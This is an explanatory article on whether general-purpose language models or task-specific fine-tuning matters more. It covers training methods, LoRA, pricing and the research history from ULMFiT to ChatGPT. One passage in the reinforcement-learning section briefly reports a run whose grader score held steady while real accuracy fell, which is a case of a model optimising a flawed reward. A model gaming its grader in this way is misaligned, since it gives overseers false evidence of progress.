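# General-purpose AI models or task-specific fine-tuning: the research debate and the commercial interests behind it

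## What is a general-purpose model, and what does adapting one involve?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models, which are built for many uses, from answering letters to writing software. A buyer can use such a model as it comes or adapt it. Some ways of adapting a model change only what goes into it, such as the instructions or documents it receives. Others train the model further, which practitioners call fine-tuning, or tuning for short. Researchers have argued since 2020 about how much this further training is worth, given that the next general-purpose model may do the same task better without it. Companies that sell models or training services have a financial interest in the answer.

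### Tokens, weights and the base model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six models, the larger of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The team published data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of training, which few developers do, so K2-Horizon is a good example of how the stages fit together.

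The network takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the weights, the billions of numbers by which the network multiplies its input. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights. The model card of *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion. Training a model means adjusting its weights, which store whatever it has learned.

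Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. The developer feeds the untrained network passages of text, and at each position a program compares the network's prediction with the token that really comes next, then shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have been more probable. Written out, the weights move so as to increase

$$\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The K2 Team ran its largest model through 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages.

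This training produces a base model, which is awkward to use because it may not answer a question even when it has learned the answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, gives the example of someone who asks a base model for the capital of France. The model may well respond with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because quiz questions in the training text usually come in lists.

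### Training that changes the weights

Continued pre-training uses the objective described above but trains the model on different text. A company that wants a legal model might train a base model on a few billion tokens of judgments and statutes. Developers do something similar with their own models. After pre-training, the K2 Team trained its largest model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents, reasoning and code, and called this stage mid-training. A model trained this way still continues a prompt more readily than it answers one.

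Supervised fine-tuning teaches the answering. The training data are now pairs, an input $x$ and the output $y$ that someone wants for it, and the weights move so as to increase

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is nearly the pre-training formula, except that only the tokens of the desired output count, so the model learns to produce outputs like those in the examples. In Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a guide to the company's own tuning service, the input is a medical research article and the output is its abstract.

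A known weakness of training a model to imitate examples is that it can learn their form without learning the judgment behind them. Verma tuned a model on thousands of records of searches in which the searcher read the results, found them inadequate and tried again with a better query. The tuned model wrote well-formed queries, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered without searching again.

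Tuning on human preferences asks people to compare answers instead of writing them. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022, months before ChatGPT, itself a tuned model. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, OpenAI first did supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples. It then collected comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Last, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. This final step maximises

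$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before. The second term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without it, the model tends to drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. A later method, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

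Reinforcement learning (RL) covers any tuning in which a model makes attempts and a grader scores them. The grader can be a model of human preferences, but for mathematics or code it can also be a program that compares the answer with a known result or runs the tests. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program scores them, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to good scores. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, so the model can find one that appears in no example. RL works only if some attempts succeed and others fail, because equal scores leave nothing to reinforce. This is why developers usually do supervised fine-tuning first. The grader must also measure the right thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on the real task fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert,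 2026) reports that developers rely heavily on other language models as graders where no program can check the answer, which brings back some of the problems with learned judges.

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, the researcher Finbarr Timbers points out that the word covers two different practices. A developer may train a model on the outputs of a competitor's leading model, or it may train its own specialist models, such as one for mathematics and one for code, and distil them into a single general model.

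### LoRA, the cheap form of tuning

All these methods can adjust every weight in the model, which is called full fine-tuning. This takes considerable memory and storage, because training must hold several numbers per weight and each tuned version is another complete copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation as a way around this, and the method has become the usual choice for customers with modest budgets.

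Most weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The user chooses the rank $r$, which is small. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added entry by entry, but specifying $BA$ takes only $r(d+k)$ numbers.

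The 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model contains matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, which is 16,777,216 weights each. At rank 16, $B$ holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and $A$ holds 16 × 4,096 = 65,536. So training adjusts 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. $B$ starts out as all zeros, which makes $BA$ zero too, and the model begins training exactly as it was. (In practice a constant factor scales $BA$. It works much like a setting for the speed of learning.)

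In return for this saving, LoRA is less flexible than full fine-tuning. A rank-16 addition can shift the matrix in at most 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning could use all 4,096. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting to one task needs few directions. Their results on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, supported this, as LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. With rank 4 on a subset of the matrices, the file stored for each tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared original, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

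Researchers still debate whether LoRA loses anything compared with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* makes the intuitive argument that tuning data are tiny compared with pre-training data, so a small add-on has enough room for them. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, which summarises the company's experiments, correctly configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices the two methods produce and found very different structure in them. Two models with equal scores on the task they were trained for might therefore behave differently on other tasks.

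### Adapting a model without training it

The simplest adaptation is a better prompt. With in-context learning, the user puts instructions, and perhaps some worked examples, before the question. A law firm might paste in ten clauses, each with its correct classification, followed by the clause it wants to classify. The examples steer the predictions for that one request but don't change the model's weights, so the firm has to send them again next time. They also take up space in the prompt.

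Retrieval does the same with documents. A search program finds passages relevant to the question and places them in the prompt. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes an early test in which a model answered questions about world leaders using Wikipedia. With a 2016 copy of the encyclopedia, it got 70% of the 2016 leaders right and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Swapping the copy changed the answers without retraining the part that writes them. For facts that change, this is a large practical advantage over storing them in the weights, but it depends on the search program finding the right passage and the model using it.

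A model can also call tools, such as web search, a calculator or a computer that runs code. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the calls, returns the results to the model and decides when to stop. Tools can raise scores considerably. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 43.5% alone and 56.0% with tools, using the same weights. The choice of harness seems to matter less, at least between good ones. On Moonshot AI's in-house coding test, the model scored 72.9 with the company's own harness and 73.7 with one from Anthropic.

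### The developer's tuning and the customer's

Every general-purpose model on sale has already been tuned extensively. Post-training is all the tuning that turns a base model into a usable one. Lambert traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Customer tuning is done by or for a company that uses a model, on that company's own data or tasks, and usually starts from the model the developer has already post-trained.

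The same techniques are used at very different scales. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens. By contrast, Microsoft's fine-tuning service accepts a training file with as few as ten examples.

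Much of the dispute over tuning runs the two together. Proof that RL made a chatbot better at mathematics is no evidence that an insurance company should train a model on its claims. Nor does a developer that stops offering tuning to customers thereby show that tuning has stopped working, since it goes on tuning its own models all the while. The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. Microsoft's guide compares a "fine-tuned model" with a "base model", and the base model in its worked example is GPT-4.1, a finished OpenAI product with all its post-training behind it. In the researchers' sense, GPT-4.1 is no base model at all. The comparison in the guide, 70–80% accuracy before tuning and 88–95% after, is therefore about what customer tuning adds to a model that OpenAI had already tuned. (The figures are the vendor's own, and the guide names no test behind them.)

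### Paid access, open weights and the price of a token

A customer's options depend on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers' software sends requests over the internet through a paid interface called an API. The developer therefore decides which adaptations to permit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a leading 2026 model, lists web search, file search and code execution as supported and fine-tuning as not supported.

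With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and tune them by any method. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 allows this free of charge, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the model's files come to 1.56 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary office computer to run. Most users of such a model rent it from a hosting company, and Willison counted seven that offered Kimi K3 at the time of release.

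Companies that rent out models, closed or open, nearly always charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Most hosts charged $3 and $15 for Kimi K3. At these prices, a request with a 10,000-token contract and a 1,000-token answer costs 12 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.5 cents on Kimi K3. Examples and retrieved documents in the prompt add to the bill at every request.

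### Three meanings of "matters more"

People who ask whether general-purpose models or task-specific tuning matters more may have any of three things in mind.

One question is whether any tuned model, regardless of cost, does a given task better than the best general-purpose model with a good prompt, documents and tools. A fair test has to give the general-purpose model all three. Many comparisons leave them out, and so overstate the benefit of tuning.

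Another consideration is quality per dollar. The price per token is a poor guide to this because models differ in how many tokens they need. OpenAI reports that in several of its evaluations GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models despite a higher price per token. Tuning can save money by making a smaller model good enough or by shortening the prompt. Microsoft reports that tuning reduced prompts from 800–1,200 tokens to 200–400. But tuning also adds the costs of collecting data, training the model and running a separate version of it, so whether it saves money overall depends on the number of requests. If a tuning project costs $50,000 and saves 4 cents a request, it breaks even after 1.25 million requests, which some companies reach in a week and others never reach.

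The last is control over when the model changes, where the data go and which requests it will answer. Customers of a closed model have little of this control. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for another leading model, safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models, and Anthropic by default keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Tuning a closed model does not change this much, since OpenAI's tuned models remain available only until the company retires the model they are built on. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has most of the control, even if it never tunes the model.

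Quality, cost and control can favor different models for the same project. A small open-weight model tuned to sort insurance claims may do the job less well than the best general-purpose model but still be the sensible choice, because it costs a tenth as much to run and the claims stay on the insurer's own computers. The following sections discuss the three separately and reach different answers.

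## Why did researchers come to think that scale makes tuning unnecessary?

In 2018, researchers normally tuned a separate copy of a language model for each task. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt many tasks when given a few examples in its prompt, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. Some researchers concluded that scale, meaning more weights, more data and more computation, would eventually remove the need for tuning. The results at the time only partly supported this, since GPT-3 did worse than the best tuned models on most tests. Within about a year, OpenAI was tuning smaller models from the same family to write code.

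### One tuned copy for each task

Before 2018, researchers usually trained a new network from scratch for each language task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. They often used existing numerical representations of single words, but the network had to learn everything else from labelled examples. Researchers in computer vision did better by tuning a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. Attempts to do the same with language mostly failed, because the network either memorised a small training set or forgot what it had learned earlier.

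Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, found a procedure that worked and called it ULMFiT. They trained a language model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, then continued its next-word training on text from the task, such as film reviews without their labels. Finally, they added a small classifier and trained it on labelled reviews. In this last stage they let the network's layers change one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output, to protect the general knowledge in the earlier layers.

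ULMFiT beat the previous best systems on six text classification tests, cutting errors by 18–24% on most of them. With only 100 labelled film reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones.

The first GPT came out the same year. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pre-trained a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models, on more than 7,000 unpublished books. Tuned copies set new records on 9 of 12 datasets, usually after only three passes through the task's examples. When the team trained the same network on the tasks alone, without pre-training, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. But GPT did worse than an older system on one small dataset, a test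 of logical inference with 2,490 training examples. GPT got 56.0% right, while the older system, which had learned several tasks together, got 61.7%.

A side experiment in that work anticipated GPT-3. Radford and colleagues classified film reviews without any tuning by adding the word "very" to the end of each review and checking whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. They devised similar methods for other tasks, and the model's scores rose steadily as pre-training went on, even though they had not trained it for any of these tasks.

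At the time, however, tuning looked like the more promising direction. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in a text and trained a network to fill them in using the words on both sides. This method is better suited to interpreting text than to generating it. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with GPT's 72.8. Each task had its own tuned copy, but producing one took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a machine that Google rents out for such work. Google had paid for the pre-training and published the pre-trained model, so anyone with labelled data could afford to tune it.

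In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues tested whether models trained on broad text still gained from extra training on text from the customer's field. They took RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on 160 gigabytes of text, and continued its pre-training separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. They then tuned each version for two classification tasks in its field and compared it with a RoBERTa without the extra pre-training.

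The benefit varied a lot. For sorting citations in computer science papers by their purpose, the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4, although the test had only 139 examples and results differed by several points between runs. For finding relations between chemicals and proteins, it rose from 81.9 to 84.2, and for sorting news by topic it stayed at 93.9. RoBERTa had already been trained on plenty of news, while the vocabulary of the scientific papers was much further from its training text. Extra training on text from the wrong field usually lowered scores. After training on computer science papers, for example, the score for spotting partisan news articles fell from 86.6 to 76.4. Further training on only the task's own unlabelled text needed less computation and beat the field-wide version on five of the eight tasks.

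Training on extra text still helps most in fields that pre-training missed, but developers now cover far more fields in pre-training and include scientific papers. Private documents are the clearest remaining gap. Some projects also still tune a copy of a model for one job. For example, *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026), a case study of a Wisconsin system, describes tuning a model with LoRA.

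### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) objected to tuning a separate copy of a model for each task. Each new task requires collecting thousands of labelled examples. A large model tuned on a narrow dataset can also pick up accidental patterns in it, and then do worse in real use than its test score suggests. Brown and colleagues also pointed out that people can often do a new language task after a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples.

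Researchers trained eight models, ranging from 125 million weights to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and tested them by in-context learning alone. "Few-shot" prompts usually contained 10 to 100 worked examples, as many as would fit into 2,048 tokens. "Zero-shot" prompts contained an instruction and no examples.

On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks, the average few-shot score on the development questions was 50.2 for the smallest model, 60.0 at 1.3 billion weights, 66.9 at 13 billion and 73.2 for GPT-3, the largest, at 175 billion. Worked examples also helped the largest model more, adding about 10 points to the smallest model's zero-shot score and 15 points to GPT-3's. This result made scale look like a substitute for tuning, because larger models seemed to be better at learning from a prompt as well as more knowledgeable.

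On the official test questions, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a tuned BERT-Large and with the best tuned result then known:

| SuperGLUE test | GPT-3, 32 examples in prompt | BERT-Large, tuned | Best tuned result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of all tasks | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
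| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 beat BERT-Large by 2.8 points with 32 examples per task, while BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 in total. But GPT-3 was about 500 times larger, and it finished 17 points behind the best tuned result. On COPA, it came close to the leader, a tuned model with 11 billion weights, a sixteenth of GPT-3's size. On WiC, it did no better than chance, though the team tried several phrasings of the question. Its best results were on tasks such as trivia, where it matched or beat tuned models that also had to answer from memory.

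A more basic problem is that the comparison changes two things at once, since GPT-3 was huge and untuned while BERT-Large was small and tuned. Brown and colleagues left tuning GPT-3 to future work, so their results don't show how much tuning would have improved it. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) rewrote each input as a fill-in-the-gap question, tuned models several orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3, and got similar performance. A year later, Hu and colleagues tuned GPT-3 itself on as few as 100 examples of an inference task. With only 100 examples, the choice of method mattered a great deal: LoRA did better than full fine-tuning, while a method that trained only some extra vectors in the input scored 37.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

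Enthusiasts could accept all this and still expect the gap to close. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay by a sceptic, sets out their reasoning fairly. More computation and data reliably reduce a model's prediction error, and since this takes no new ideas, somebody will do it. The error might keep falling until only the real randomness of text is left. The weak step is assuming that lower prediction error leads to success on tasks. GPT-3 had much lower error than its predecessors but still scored no better than chance on WiC. Some practitioners also objected that spending a few days labelling examples usually worked better than spending them looking for a good prompt.

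As the enthusiasts predicted, prompting became the normal way to use a model. Any who thought size alone would be enough were wrong, because the models people now prompt have had extensive post-training, including the instruction tuning that followed GPT-3.

### Does "The Bitter Lesson" count against tuning?

People who favour scale often cite an essay from the year before GPT-3. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew on 70 years of AI research for an argument with four premises:

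1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run it stops helping and even holds back progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which applies more computation to search and learning.

Sutton's argument assumes that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a method that seems too expensive at the start of a project may be affordable soon after the project ends. He concluded that researchers should work on general methods that improve as computation grows. His examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997 after many researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and Go, where search combined with learning through self-play succeeded in the same way 20 years later. In speech recognition,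 statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

Sutton argues against relying on knowledge that experts put in by hand, and the writer Michael Nielsen reads the essay the same way. Tuning, however, is a form of learning, and reinforcement learning in particular is close to the self-play that Sutton praises. His "general methods" are also different from general-purpose models. If anything, his examples show general methods producing very good specialized systems, such as the 1997 chess computer, which used special hardware and could only play chess.

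One version of the argument does apply to tuning. A company's labelled examples also contain human judgment, and tuning on them may give an advantage that disappears when the next general-purpose model arrives. This assumes that the next model's training will cover whatever a model would learn from the company's examples, which is plausible for film reviews but much less so for an insurer's internal rules on claims. Unlike hand-written chess knowledge, the examples also stay useful when a bigger model arrives, because the company can tune that model on them. The essay is therefore a better argument against elaborate engineering around one model than against tuning.

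Support for Sutton's view is also easy to exaggerate. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of people who work on language processing. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought that existing techniques, with more computation and data, could solve every important problem in the field. Half thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary, and the later success of models without it is evidence against their view. The survey is weak evidence about tuning, because the existing techniques included tuning.

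### How much data does pre-training replace?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured what pre-training is worth to a model that someone then tunes. They pre-trained models of many sizes on English text, tuned them on varying amounts of Python code, and trained other models of the same sizes on Python alone. When Python was scarce, the following law fitted the results:

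$$D_T = k \times D_F^{\alpha} \times N^{\beta}$$

- $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for tuning, in characters.
- $N$ is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and token positions.
- $D_T$ is the "effective data transferred": the additional Python that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to predict Python equally well.
- $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the experiments. For English to Python, $k$ = 19,000, $\alpha$ = 0.18 and $\beta$ = 0.38.

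Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python. Then $D_F^{\alpha}$ is about 9.7 and $N^{\beta}$ about 774, which gives

$$D_T \approx 19{,}000 \times 9.7 \times 774 \approx 142 \text{ million characters.}$$

Pre-training on English was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model saw in tuning. Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of roughly 1,000 from the measured curves, so the law is accurate to within a factor of about two in this case. With ten times as much Python to tune on, $D_T$ rises only to about 216 million characters, or 72 times the tuning data, so the multiplier from pre-training shrinks as a customer's data grows.

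Model size has a stronger effect than the amount of tuning data. Ten times as many weights multiply $D_T$ by 2.4, while a hundred times as much tuning data multiplies it by 2.3. A company that finds labelled data expensive may thus do better to tune a larger model than to collect more examples. Larger models needed less tuning data, but every model in the comparison that benefited from scale was still tuned.

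Hernandez and colleagues tried to connect the law with prompting. For a model of GPT-3's size given a single character of Python, the law implies that pre-training on English is worth about 370 million characters of Python. Another 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8, which might explain why a few examples in a prompt help so much. They called the estimate speculative, with good reason, since it extrapolates far beyond their experiments and treats text in a prompt as training data.

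Pre-training can also hurt performance. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did worse if they had been pre-trained on English than if they had started from random weights. This was true even with 10 or 100 times the amount of Python beyond which more barely helps. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification. Their explanation is that pre-training leaves the weights at a starting point that suits English, and the model then has trouble moving away from it. The head start from pre-training outweighs this problem only when there is little Python. They didn't search for training settings that might fix the problem, and they thought large models might behave differently.

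*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports a related effect in newer models of various sizes. Past some point, longer pre-training makes a model's weights more fragile, so later changes to them do more damage. The effect is worst when the tuning task is unlike the pre-training data. This matters to customers because developers often train small models for a very long time to make them good and cheap to run, and these are the models customers can most easily afford to tune.

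A later formula puts a limit on what pre-training can replace. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the error after tuning as

$$L = (G + A\,p^{-a})\,f^{-b} + E,$$

where $p$ measures the amount of pre-training, $f$ is the number of tuning examples, $E$ is error that no amount of data removes, and the other letters are fitted constants. As pre-training grows, the term with $A$ shrinks towards zero, but $G$ remains, and only more tuning examples reduce its contribution. If $G$ is large for some task, general pre-training alone won't master it. The formula leaves no room for ossification, however, since in it more pre-training never hurts.

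### Codex, the early counterexample

OpenAI soon had a case where tuning mattered more than size. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tuned GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub to produce Codex. They tested it on 164 programming problems they wrote by hand, because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem had several small programs to check whether the model's code worked.

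With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex solved 28.8% and GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion weights whose training text included some code, solved 11.4%. A Codex with only 300 million weights solved 13.2%, so having the right data made up for a twentyfold difference in size. Further tuning on correct, self-contained functions raised the largest model's score to 37.7%. Within the Codex family, scores still rose smoothly with the number of weights. A separate version of Codex later powered GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant.

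Chen and colleagues had expected GPT's knowledge of English to help. But models that started from GPT's weights ended up no better than models that started from scratch, although they got there faster. The researchers suspected that this was because the code dataset was so large. That agrees with the transfer law, under which the multiplier from pre-training shrinks as tuning data grow. Codex trained on 100 billion tokens, far more than an ordinary customer has, and it is more like a separate model for code than a lightly adjusted general model.

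Codex therefore shows that size can't make up for missing data, but it doesn't show that programming needs its own model. Developers can include code in general pre-training instead. They have since done so routinely, and general-purpose models have overtaken many specialised ones.

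## How did ChatGPT change the view of fine-tuning?

OpenAI tuned Codex for one kind of work, writing Python. In the autumn of 2021, two other groups instead used tuning to make models better at tasks that were missing from the tuning data. They succeeded, and OpenAI soon did something similar with requests from its own customers. This line of work led to ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Although ChatGPT was itself a tuned model, it convinced many researchers that tuning a model for a single task was obsolete.

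### Tuning on many tasks at once

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google fine-tuned a pre-trained model with 137 billion weights on 62 existing research datasets, covering tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned its examples into plain requests, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN.

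The FLAN paper tested whether the model could handle types of task it had not been tuned on. It sorted the 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and left the whole cluster being tested out of tuning. A model tested on logical inference, for example, had not been tuned on any inference datasets. FLAN still beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. On 10 of them, it beat GPT-3 even when only GPT-3 had examples.

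The instructions were essential, because the model did much worse on new tasks when Wei and colleagues tuned it on the same data without them. Adding more clusters to the tuning data kept raising scores on the tasks they had left out. But instruction tuning did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which pre-training already teaches. It also made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because the tuning tasks used up their capacity.

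A large academic and industry collaboration got a different result for small models in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021). They tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, in much the same way. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from tasks it hadn't been tuned on, with a sixteenth of the weights, and even a 3-billion-weight version improved. Sanh and colleagues thought the difference from FLAN might come from a different kind of pre-training and from more varied prompts, which 36 volunteers had written, but they didn't test either explanation.

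The T0 paper also tested GPT-3 on ten phrasings of one inference task. GPT-3 got 58.8% right with one phrasing, but its median score across the other nine was 53%, barely better than guessing. GPT-3's published scores therefore depended partly on finding a good prompt. T0 seemed less sensitive to the wording.

### InstructGPT and what customers asked for

FLAN and T0 were trained on research datasets, which mostly consist of tasks that a program can mark automatically, but OpenAI's customers mostly wanted other things. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted the prompts that customers had typed into the company's test page. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering.

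They therefore hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to such prompts and to rank the models' answers. The reward model, the second of InstructGPT's three steps, turns a vague idea of a good answer into a number. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the model learned from every pair. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

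$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the preferences people expressed more probable. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, so a moderate amount of human work produces many comparisons.

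The best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better with worked examples in its prompt, but InstructGPT still won 71% of those comparisons. (The prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one.)

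The choice of tuning data mattered a lot too. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned versions of GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT, which was tuned on only a few tens of thousands of examples, to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

Most test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could bias these preferences towards InstructGPT, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also had similar preferences. The comparison doesn't show that the small model contained as much knowledge as the large one. People were judging whether an answer followed the prompt, and GPT-3's answers often didn't, despite all the knowledge it contained. RL also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension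 and translation, though mixing pre-training text back into the RL stage recovered much of the loss.

The test prompts came from users whose data OpenAI had not used in training. This matters to customers because OpenAI had tuned the model once, and these users also got better answers.

### One tuned model for everyone

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Interconnects, post-training at the time consisted of InstructGPT's three steps. Users noticed that a plain request was enough. One model now classified, summarised and translated passably without a separately fine-tuned copy for each task, and anyone could try it in a browser.

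Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about this period. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said a competitor's paper would normally eliminate one project, but ChatGPT had eliminated entire types of research. At a leading conference a week after ChatGPT's release, people asked whether it would be the last. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, watched older students abandon dissertation topics because the only work left was applying the language model.

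The change also affected researchers' work. Nazneen Rajani's manager at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told her that the company had fired part of its research team and that everyone who remained would work on either pre-training or post-training. Researchers still tuned models, but the aim was now to make one general assistant.

The technology behind ChatGPT was less surprising to people who had already used its predecessors. When Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got access to GPT-3 in 2020, he tested it on the topics of his recent doctoral students' dissertations and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month.

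These researchers were mostly recalling which problems still seemed worth an academic's time. Researchers can lose interest in a problem once a general model handles it fairly well, but a company with ten million documents to sort still cares about the last few points of accuracy and the cost of each request. The interviews contain no measurements that would settle this, and several of the researchers disagreed with the mood. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen didn't think anyone had solved language. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India described the early plan there of letting models work in English and translating the output. She pointed out that a maths problem about dividing a key lime pie makes little sense to most Indians, even in a good Hindi translation.

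### Could cheap tuning copy ChatGPT?

While academics worried that general-purpose models had made their work pointless, others thought ChatGPT showed how much fine-tuning could do. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of base models with up to 65 billion parameters. If fine-tuning had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT, perhaps anyone could turn LLaMA into a similar chatbot by fine-tuning it on examples generated by ChatGPT.

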